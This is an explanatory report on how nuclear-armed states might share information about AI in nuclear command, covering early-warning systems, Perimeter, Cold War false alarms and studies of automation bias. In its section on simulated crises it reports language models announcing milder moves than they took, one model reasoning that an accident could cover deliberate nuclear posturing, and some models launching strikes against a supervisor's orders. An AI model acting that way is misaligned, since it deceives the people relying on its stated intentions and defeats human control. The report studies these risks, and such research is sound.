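# How States Share Information About the Risks of AI in Nuclear Decision-Making

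## What does AI do in nuclear command systems?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. American specialists describe its purpose as "always/never", meaning that an authorised order must always get through and no weapon may ever fire without one. Computers have been used for both parts of this task since the Cold War. Nuclear-armed states are now considering newer kinds of artificial intelligence, and each knows little of what the others are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 officials and specialists, records the fear that a state will assume the worst, for instance that a rival has connected its warning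 sensors directly to its missiles.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Five of them, known to diplomats as the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), count as nuclear-weapon states under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the five promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and all members review progress at periodic Review Conferences. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so talks among the P5 or the treaty's members leave out some nuclear-armed states.

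Rivals can share information without giving up weapons. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a briefing, that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand. A notification is a message in an agreed form about an event, such as a missile test, that the other side might mistake for an attack. Verification is more demanding because it involves checking, through inspections, sensors or data, that a state does what it has promised. Track 1 is official dialogue between governments. Track 2 is dialogue between experts outside government, and in track 1.5 officials join those experts privately. Unofficial meetings can include states outside the P5. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a two-day workshop on military AI and nuclear escalation for diplomats and experts, including people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

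### One warning, from satellite to silo

In a December 1992 interview, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, described how much time Soviet leaders had to respond to an American nuclear attack. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Korobushin said that satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had the trajectory, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to make ready. This left the leadership a little under 13 minutes to hear the news, decide whether to believe it and choose a response, which Korobushin thought was ample.

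*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes the Russian chain from early warning to launch. Infrared satellites watch for launches, and radars along the country's edge track the last part of the flight. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase terminal, the Cheget, and permission to launch requires a code from at least two of them. A command post in a bunker 30 metres below a town near Moscow is in constant contact with the missile units, where almost 6,000 officers are on duty. SIPRI (2025), however, lists Russia, along with France and the United States, among the states whose leader can order a strike alone.

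AI could be used at almost every stage of nuclear command. Software can flag anomalies in data from warning sensors or spot launch preparations in satellite images. Data fusion merges many feeds into one picture, which the United States already does for early warning with rule-based programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For threat assessment, Saltini (2025) suggests in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that AI could vet possible launches before anyone alerts a leader, and perhaps distinguish one type of attack from another. War planners prepare strike options in advance, and software could draft, compare or revise these during a crisis. It could also check that messages are genuine. Cyber defence is needed at every stage, because an intruder at one stage could corrupt the next.

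In nuclear command systems, "AI" can refer to either rule-based software or machine learning. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote, and it performs well as long as its programmers foresaw the situation. It has helped with targeting, missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders since the Cold War. Machine-learning systems find patterns in data on their own. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning that underlies today's large language models, uses many layers of artificial neurons, and its designers often cannot explain the results.

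Designers wanted to remove people from the early stages of the warning process before the newer AI methods existed. Ryabikhin recounts that the designers of the Soviet warning satellites planned a visual channel so that an operator could judge the picture alongside the automatic system, but later dropped it. They argued that leading specialists had written and repeatedly tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion. The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 chose not to report as real an alarm that turned out to be false.

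### Launching, advising and hunting

Most public alarm concerns a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. This is the easiest use of AI to renounce, since few leaders want to hand over that power, and just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear use. But a promise that a person will decide whether to use a weapon leaves open how much is left to the machine afterwards. Russia's Poseidon, for example, is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

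SIPRI divides decision-support software, which advises the people who make decisions, into programs that describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. Even a program that only describes a situation can push a leader towards escalation through its layout or wording. If a president orders a strike because a display wrongly shows a confirmed attack, a human has still made the decision, and no pledge of human control has been broken.

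AI can also influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that intelligence tools and conventional sensors will feed nuclear decisions indirectly, and that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. If a government needs such a rule to know when AI has shaped the information its own president sees, rival governments are unlikely to be able to tell from abroad.

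AI in conventional and cyber forces could also make nuclear war more likely, even if people make every decision and no AI is used in the nuclear chain of command. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers best guarantee this ability because they survive by hiding, but better image analysis and tracking could help an enemy find them. A state that expects to lose its retaliatory force has a reason to fire early. That undermines strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

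SIPRI assesses that large and varied arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, because an attacker must destroy hardened and scattered targets as well as find them. India, North Korea and Pakistan have more to fear because their forces are smaller. China is probably building up its arsenal partly because it worries about American conventional capabilities. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Such strikes are harder to interpret when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so Washington could mistake a cyberattack meant to blind conventional missile defences for the opening of a nuclear war.

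A state that promises never to automate nuclear launch answers only one of several questions a rival would have about its use of AI. The rival would still want to know which software processes radar data before it reaches the president, and whether the state is using AI to look for the rival's submarines.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something close to an automatic launcher, and it remains the standard example in this debate. Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, is a back-up command system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack kills the leadership and cuts its links to the missiles.

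Perimeter undoubtedly exists. The commander of Russia's rocket forces told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was on combat duty, as Ryabikhin reports. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test in detail, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet general staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a coded message that activated a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site. That rocket relayed the order from space to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an unremarkable test. Its sensors could follow the missiles without detecting how the launch order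 had travelled, which was the point of the exercise.

Accounts differ on how much the system does without human action. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. Korobushin said that sensors for light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, but also that "the system is not on" until a crisis. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises four steps described by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped to build the system. Officials switch it on; it checks for signs of nuclear explosions; if it detects them, it tries to contact the leadership; if nobody answers, its conditions for retaliation are met. Yarynich said that authority then passes to duty officers in a bunker, who make the final decision. Two other Soviet insiders told interviewers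 in the early 1990s that their superiors had rejected a fully automatic version.

Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, most likely stays inactive in peacetime and keeps a few people in the launch chain. This is inferred from the recollections of retired personnel, and Russia has published no description to confirm it. There is even less support for the claim that Perimeter uses artificial intelligence, which Ryabikhin reports as unconfirmed information. RAND, an American research institute, nevertheless modelled the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows launch without orders from national leaders, and treated a false indication of attack within that system as one of three routes to accidental nuclear war.

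Yarynich argued that the design discouraged hasty launches. A leader with an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. The argument is reasonable, but secrecy partly undermines it. An American president who did not know of the system, or did not know that officers in the bunker could refuse, would not be reassured by it. In a crisis, the most useful facts would be whether someone had turned Perimeter on and whether a person could still stop it. In the summer of 2025, the public instead saw former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev post an online taunt about the Dead Hand, after which Donald Trump announced that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

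The United States pursued the same goal with less technology and more reliance on officers. Blair found that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders held advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### What outsiders know about present use

The American record is the longest, but it contains conflicting accounts. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US armed forces have for years used narrow AI tools, both inside and outside NC3, to process signals intelligence and early warning. Shanahan wrote three months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The two accounts are compatible only if they use "AI" or "directly" in different senses. The difference matters because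 a government could say in good faith that its nuclear command contained no AI while running software that a rival would certainly call AI.

It is clearer how the United States plans to use AI in nuclear command than how it uses it now. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", subordinate to human authority. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and also integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast from March 2026, the former State Department official Chris McGuire went further, saying that AI has to be throughout NC3,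 with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president.

Analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. One reason adoption has been slow is that much of the equipment in American NC3, which consists of more than 200 separate programs, is too old to run modern AI. It is unclear from public sources whether anyone has put generative AI, which writes text and makes images, into the system.

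Ryabikhin describes successive generations of Russian automated combat management, the newest of which can send orders directly to launchers and retarget some missiles in flight. That description would fit conventional software as well as machine learning. The specialists at the Federation's workshop had little public information on China beyond a general drive towards "intelligent" warfare under an increasingly centralised command. They also noted that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI to their own detriment. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command. He may well be right about the direction, but there is public evidence of hardly any specific system in China or Russia.

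France and Britain have committed to human control but have not given a comparable public account of their software. Saltini includes both among the five states considering AI for nuclear operations, and calls the United States the most open of the group. Even less public information is available about India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. A 2020 SIPRI study found that every nuclear-armed state had made military AI a priority, but that finding concerns armed forces in general. Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the White House until 2025, said on the same podcast as McGuire that how states integrate AI into their militaries is "obviously a well-kept secret".

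### What could go wrong, and what could improve

Bad data is the most basic problem. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state, so developers must train a warning system on tests, simulations and peacetime launches, and learning systems often perform poorly when conditions differ from their training. A vision model can detect an object that is not there. An enemy can cause more errors by planting altered examples in the training data (data poisoning) or by changing an input in ways a person would not notice. Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 too brittle for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, but developers still have no recordings of a real attack to train them on.

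Such errors are hard to catch because the models are opaque. A large model contains billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. Most experts cannot trace how these produced a given output even with ample time, and a duty officer may have only minutes. Saltini notes that designers can make a model easier to interpret, but that doing so somewhat reduces its performance.

People often accept a computer's output without scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias, so they may not catch its errors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a considerable literature shows people following machine instructions even when they can see reasons not to. Conversely, an operator who distrusts the system may ignore a correct warning. Skills also fade with disuse, so an officer who has relied on software for years may struggle to take over when it fails. Researchers have also found language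 models choosing harsher options than people did in simulated crises, which matters if a model drafts the choices given to decision-makers.

These faults can compound. Shanahan particularly worries that one model's mistake will become another model's input and seem more credible as it is passed along. The old Soviet procedure paired satellites with radar, which was useful because heat sensors and radar beams tend to fail for different reasons. That protection could be lost if a single program cleans and interprets both feeds, because one flaw in the program could make both falsely confirm an attack.

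The claimed benefits of AI are still serious. It could sort through a growing volume of sensor data and rule out some false alarms before they reach senior officials. Software does not tire or panic, as the Soviet satellite designers pointed out. It can also predict equipment failures, a use that participants in the Federation's workshop considered nearly free of risk. Saltini sees the most promise in narrow tasks where a separate system can take over if the AI fails.

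Advocates most value AI's potential to give leaders more time to think by processing data faster. Some workshop participants welcomed this idea. Others expected faster analysis to encourage faster decisions on both sides, speeding up the crisis until the time saved was lost. They added that a state can gain time in other ways, including changes of doctrine, and that nobody has properly compared the alternatives.

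Korobushin's timetable also suggests that AI could add little warning time without removing a safeguard. His 14 minutes began when radar could confirm the missile's trajectory, and no algorithm can bring a missile over the horizon sooner. Faster processing might save seconds or a few minutes around that point. A large gain would require relying on satellites alone, at 30 minutes, and giving up the second sensor that exists to catch their errors. States differ in how much they need the extra time. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch on warning, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime and would take longer to fire regardless of their computers.

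## What information could lower the risk of a nuclear mistake?

A leader who receives a warning of attack has minutes to judge whether it is true. What a rival government says at that moment, or told the leader's staff in earlier years, may affect that judgement. Some of the information that states could exchange is easy to share but would make little difference, while some would make a large difference but could also help an attacker.

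### Six things a state could share

Doctrine, including any limits a state sets on its own use of AI, is the easiest information to share because describing it reveals little sensitive information. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Such statements help rival planners, who would otherwise prepare for the worst. They are useful in peacetime, when governments decide how quickly their forces must be able to fire. The pledge helps little once an alarm has sounded, because a human could also have ordered a surprise attack.

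Pledges are hard to interpret without shared definitions. In China, according to Su and colleagues, "NC3" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, whereas the American term covers the infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to directing forces. "Human control" could mean that a person must approve each step, or that a person watches and can intervene, and governments have mostly not said which they mean. Agreed definitions would help everyone who reads the pledges, including states without nuclear weapons. Sharing definitions carries little risk, although a careful reader can learn from what a government excludes. For example, a government that insists data fusion does not count as AI hints at how it fuses its own data. Diplomats have to settle definitions in peacetime because there will be no time to do so during an alert.

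Sharing testing methods would do more to make the equipment itself safer. Engineers could explain how they check that a model gives the same answer twice, or how they test a warning system with corrupted data, without disclosing how their own system scored. A country with less experience would gain the most, but the country sharing its methods would also gain, since it is the likely target if its rival's system reports an attack that isn't happening. Test results are far more sensitive because failures reveal a system's weaknesses, and outsiders would struggle to check the results. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with missiles. Inspectors enforcing a Cold War treaty could tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by measuring neutrons, but nobody has a comparable instrument for predicting whether a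 neural network will do harm. Exchanges about testing are best held in peacetime, when engineers can still change the design.

A state can also share details of past failures. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens falsely show Soviet missiles, and any country with similar electronics had reason to want the details. Engineers can use such information to look for the same fault in peacetime, and an officer may recognise the fault in a crisis. The recipient can also check for it on its own equipment instead of relying on a rival's word. But sharing these details can be risky, because an enemy that knows which fault resembles an attack may learn how to disguise a real attack as that fault.

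Notice of an incident is useful only while the incident is under way. A state whose autonomous drone has strayed towards a border, or whose forces have gone on alert because of a software error, could tell its rival before the rival draws its own conclusions. Both sides gain if the recipient believes the message, although the sender must admit a malfunction while an enemy could still exploit it. Su and colleagues suggest dedicated hotlines for AI-related operations, particularly between India and Pakistan. But a hotline may be too slow in some crises. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. A notice must also reach the people watching the early-warning screens, which did not happen when Norway announced a research rocket launch in 1995.

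A government may also learn that someone else is trying to deceive its rival. A third state or an armed group could corrupt the data used to train a warning system, send the system false signals, or circulate a faked video of a leader. Deepfakes spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. If warned of such a plot, the rival could clean its data in peacetime or discount a false report in a crisis. This is probably the hardest of the six kinds of information to share, because it tends to reveal how the sender found out. It is also the hardest to accept, because a government that had just launched a real attack would want its victim to believe that hackers had faked the warning.

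### How much should one alarm count?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, can be used to compare the effects of such information. It weighs how often a real attack would produce a given piece of evidence against how often something harmless would. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any country's system.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000. If an attack comes, the warning system sounds the alarm 95% of the time. If no attack comes, it still sounds the alarm on 1 night in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. Over ten million such nights there would be 1,000 attacks, of which 950 set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. A leader who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of attack at about 950 in 10,950, or 8.7%:

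$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.0001\times 0.95}{0.0001\times 0.95+0.9999\times 0.001}\approx 0.087$$

Now suppose a rival shares a lesson from one of its own failures, and engineers find the same fault at home. They discover that, because of the fault, this type of alarm goes off on 1 peaceful night in 100, ten times as often as they had thought. The same alarm then implies a 0.9% chance of attack.

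A reassuring message can lower the estimated chance of attack. Suppose the estimate is again 8.7%, and the rival says it has launched nothing. If an innocent government would be four times as likely as an attacker to send that message, the estimate falls to 2.3%. If an attacker would be just as likely to send it, the estimate stays at 8.7%. A bare denial changes the estimate little, because an attacker could easily send one too. To lower it much, the rival has to add something that an attacker would find hard to fake or damaging to its plans, such as letting the other side watch its bombers return to base.

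The estimated chance of attack before the alarm also matters a great deal. In a severe crisis, a leader might put that chance at 1 in 100 on a given night, and the same alarm from the same equipment would then imply a 91% chance of attack.

| What the leader knows | Chance of attack, quiet period (starting from 1 in 10,000) | Chance of attack, severe crisis (starting from 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
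| Alarm alone | 8.7% | 91% |
| Alarm, plus a lesson that this type of false alarm is ten times as common as believed | 0.9% | 49% |
| Alarm, plus a message four times likelier from an innocent sender | 2.3% | 71% |
| Alarm, plus a message an attacker would send just as readily | 8.7% | 91% |
| Alarm, but an independent second system stays silent | 0.5% | 32% |
| Alarm, and an independent second system also sounds | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
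| Alarm, and a copy of the same system also sounds | 8.7% | 91% |

In the crisis column, even a valuable lesson leaves the leader with odds of about 50-50, which is an argument for sharing information that keeps the starting figure low, such as credible doctrine. The rule also doesn't determine how a leader should act on the result. A leader with secure forces can wait at 49%, while one with vulnerable forces may be tempted to fire at 9%.

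### Two systems with the same flaw

The last two rows of the table concern a second warning system with the same error rates as the first. If the two systems err independently, they will rarely raise false alarms on the same night, so alarms from both are strong evidence of an attack. A copy of the first system using the same data would raise the same false alarms, so its alarm adds no evidence.

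A leader can also badly overestimate the chance of attack when two warning systems share only some of their flaws. Suppose only one false alarm in ten comes from a flaw that both systems share. If both systems sound an alarm in a quiet period, the chance of attack is then 47%, but a leader who believed the systems were independent would put it at 98.9%.

Two AI systems could easily share a flaw by accident. Different contractors might train their models on the same simulated launches or build on the same commercial model. Buying the second system from another company would not remove the shared flaw.

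### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, analysts at NORAD, the North American air defence command in Colorado, saw a massive Soviet missile attack on their screens. According to UPI (2019), the computers had treated a launch drill as real, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents, attributes the error to routine testing of an overworked computer system. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. This timing is hard to reconcile with the National Security Archive's finding that NORAD concluded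 an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

A drill is meant to look like an attack, so the screens showed few clues to where the data came from. The satellites provided an independent check. In the illustrative figures, the absence of a satellite warning would lower the chance of attack from 8.7% to 0.5%, a larger drop than a Soviet denial could have produced.

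The false alarm gave the two governments a chance to discuss what had gone wrong. Reports of the incident alarmed the Soviet leadership, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Washington a letter of complaint. According to Unredacted's *False Warning of a “Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States”* (2012), Pentagon officials took the letter for a polemical ploy and drafted a harsh reply that called his claims about accidental war "inaccurate and unacceptable", although a State Department official had advised a serious conversation about nuclear safeguards. Both countries used computers to watch for missiles, and each could have learned from the other's mistakes.

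On 3 June 1980 American command posts received another warning. Their screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government files. Bomber crews had begun to man their aircraft, but operators suspected a fault because the numbers were erratic, and the cause turned out to be a computer chip. This was one of three incidents that May and June. Afterward, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive.

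The jumping numbers were useful evidence because a broken chip was much more likely than an attack to produce them. An AI system that smoothed out inconsistent readings before anyone saw them could remove that clue. A state that had noticed this problem in its own tests could warn a rival about it without describing its radars.

Time was even shorter in another false alarm of the period, when an American system reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That is very little time for two governments to exchange messages and decide whether to believe them, so information from a rival would have had to reach the duty crew long before, through their training or a manual.

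The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came at a worse moment. Oko, a partly automated satellite warning system, malfunctioned and showed incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov chose not to report the alarm as real, but his superiors might have been more ready to believe it. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and by 1983 the Soviet leader, had made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would attack in 1983 under cover of NATO exercises. People with such fears start much closer to the right-hand column of the table. The most useful information the United States could have given them was a credible account of the exercises, well before any alarm.

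In these cases, each side resolved its own alarms without a message from its rival. Satellite data showed that the 1979 alarm was false, the odd behaviour of the screens revealed the fault in 1980, and an officer doubted his equipment in 1983. This suggests that exchanges between rivals could do the most good by improving each side's own checks in advance.

### Language models in simulated crises

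States can discuss published experiments without revealing anything about their command systems. The best-known experiments test the advice language models give, but do not cover missile detection.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player.

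Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different figure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, from choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said, "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold."

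The results on messages and accidents are more relevant to information exchange than the headline result. The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's low-level moves matched 84% of the time, but 60% of its high-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent who judged Claude's messages by its low-level record would have trusted its announcements of high-level actions too much. A government that has sent honest notices of routine missile tests for years could exploit its reputation in the same way.

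Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Some players took advantage of this. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident its opponent did not know about might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Notifying the opponent of an accident would have been valuable, but the opponent would have had good reason to doubt the notice.

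Payne deliberately used artificial conditions, with invented states and rules for winning, and some of the instructions warned players that an opportunity might not come again. These conditions may have encouraged escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario. The experiment also had only 21 games, and no human players went through the same crises for comparison.

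A much larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned escalation and 25 each concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

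In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Neither figure is a fixed property of the model, and the difference probably comes from the set-up. A player who can lose, and who makes about 16 moves in an average game, has more reasons and more chances to use nuclear weapons than an adviser answering one multiple-choice question.

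The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which a user who asked only once would not have seen. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so greater consistency did not necessarily mean greater caution. The country the model was advising affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when it was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others.

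In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in what they recommended. But the scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether two models make the same errors, which matters if different models are to check one another. Similarity also varied by subject, with DeepSeek and GLM the most alike on escalation but far apart on arms control.

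The multiple-choice format left out some sensible responses, such as asking for more information, which a good adviser might well do first when an alarm is ambiguous. All the prompts were in English, and no human experts answered the same questions. Still, earlier experiments found similar dangers. Fujimoto and Benz describe one in which all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In another they describe, which tested 12 later models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

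The benchmark is an example of a testing method that rivals could share. Jensen and colleagues released the scenarios, prompts and responses, so a Russian or Chinese laboratory could run the same tests on a military model that it would never show to Washington. The laboratory could then report unstable answers without identifying the model.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

Governments that promise human control rely on people to notice when automated advice is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst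 then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, background and skill, the estimates rose to 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. Military training may explain the gap, though the experiment cannot prove it. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

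Participants wrongly rejected the AI's advice more often than they over-trusted it. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

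The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was unfinished. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. An officer who hears that a contractor or a foreign government has thoroughly tested a system is in much the same position.

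Making automation more accurate does not stop people from over-trusting it. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of over-trust when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that is right for ten years may therefore leave its crew less prepared for an error. A little knowledge of AI does not necessarily help either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults and found a pattern resembling the overconfidence of beginners.

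Identifying aircraft in a survey differs greatly from judging a nuclear warning. The West Point experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how a crew might miss a real attack. It also tested people individually, whereas officers in a nuclear alert consult one another, compare sensors and follow rehearsed procedures while fearing for their lives.

The simulations with language models have a similar gap, because they tested commercial models, and a military version with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave quite differently. None of this research measures how often an actual warning system raises a false alarm, and the Bayes example depends heavily on that rate. To estimate it, researchers would need the classified sensor data, the software in use, and a record of the false alarms that crews have already caught.

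## What have hotlines and launch notifications achieved?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. Over the next half-century they added channels for nuclear accidents, encounters at sea, missile launches and changes in their nuclear forces. In 2002 a much wider group of countries adopted a voluntary code that includes launch notices.

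| Channel | Who sends | What the message contains | How fast | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Heads of government | Anything they choose to write | Prompt delivery on arrival | To deliver messages, but not to send or answer them |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Either government, mainly by hotline | Nuclear accidents, unknown objects on warning systems, signs of interference | Immediately | Binding if the event could create a risk of nuclear war |
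| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Ships' crews by signal, navies through attachés | Manoeuvres nearby, dangerous activities planned | On the spot, or three to five days ahead | Binding |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Duty officers in each capital | Notices in agreed formats | As each agreement requires | Binding for the listed notices |
| Launch notices (1988) | Duty officers, through the centres | Date, launch area and impact area | At least 24 hours ahead | Binding for intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles |
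| Hague Code (2002) | Subscribing states, through a shared website | Class of missile or space rocket, launch window, area and direction | Before launch, with no set interval | Voluntary |
| New START (2011–2026) | Duty officers, through the centres | Movements and status of nuclear forces | Varied, e.g. 48 hours before certain missiles left the factory | Binding |

### Messages between leaders

The hotline began as a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), a telegraph line ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, so each country supplied the other with four sets of its own teleprinters. Later agreements moved the link to satellites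 and added facsimile. Writing is slower than talking, but it leaves a record and gives staff time to check a translation before anyone replies.

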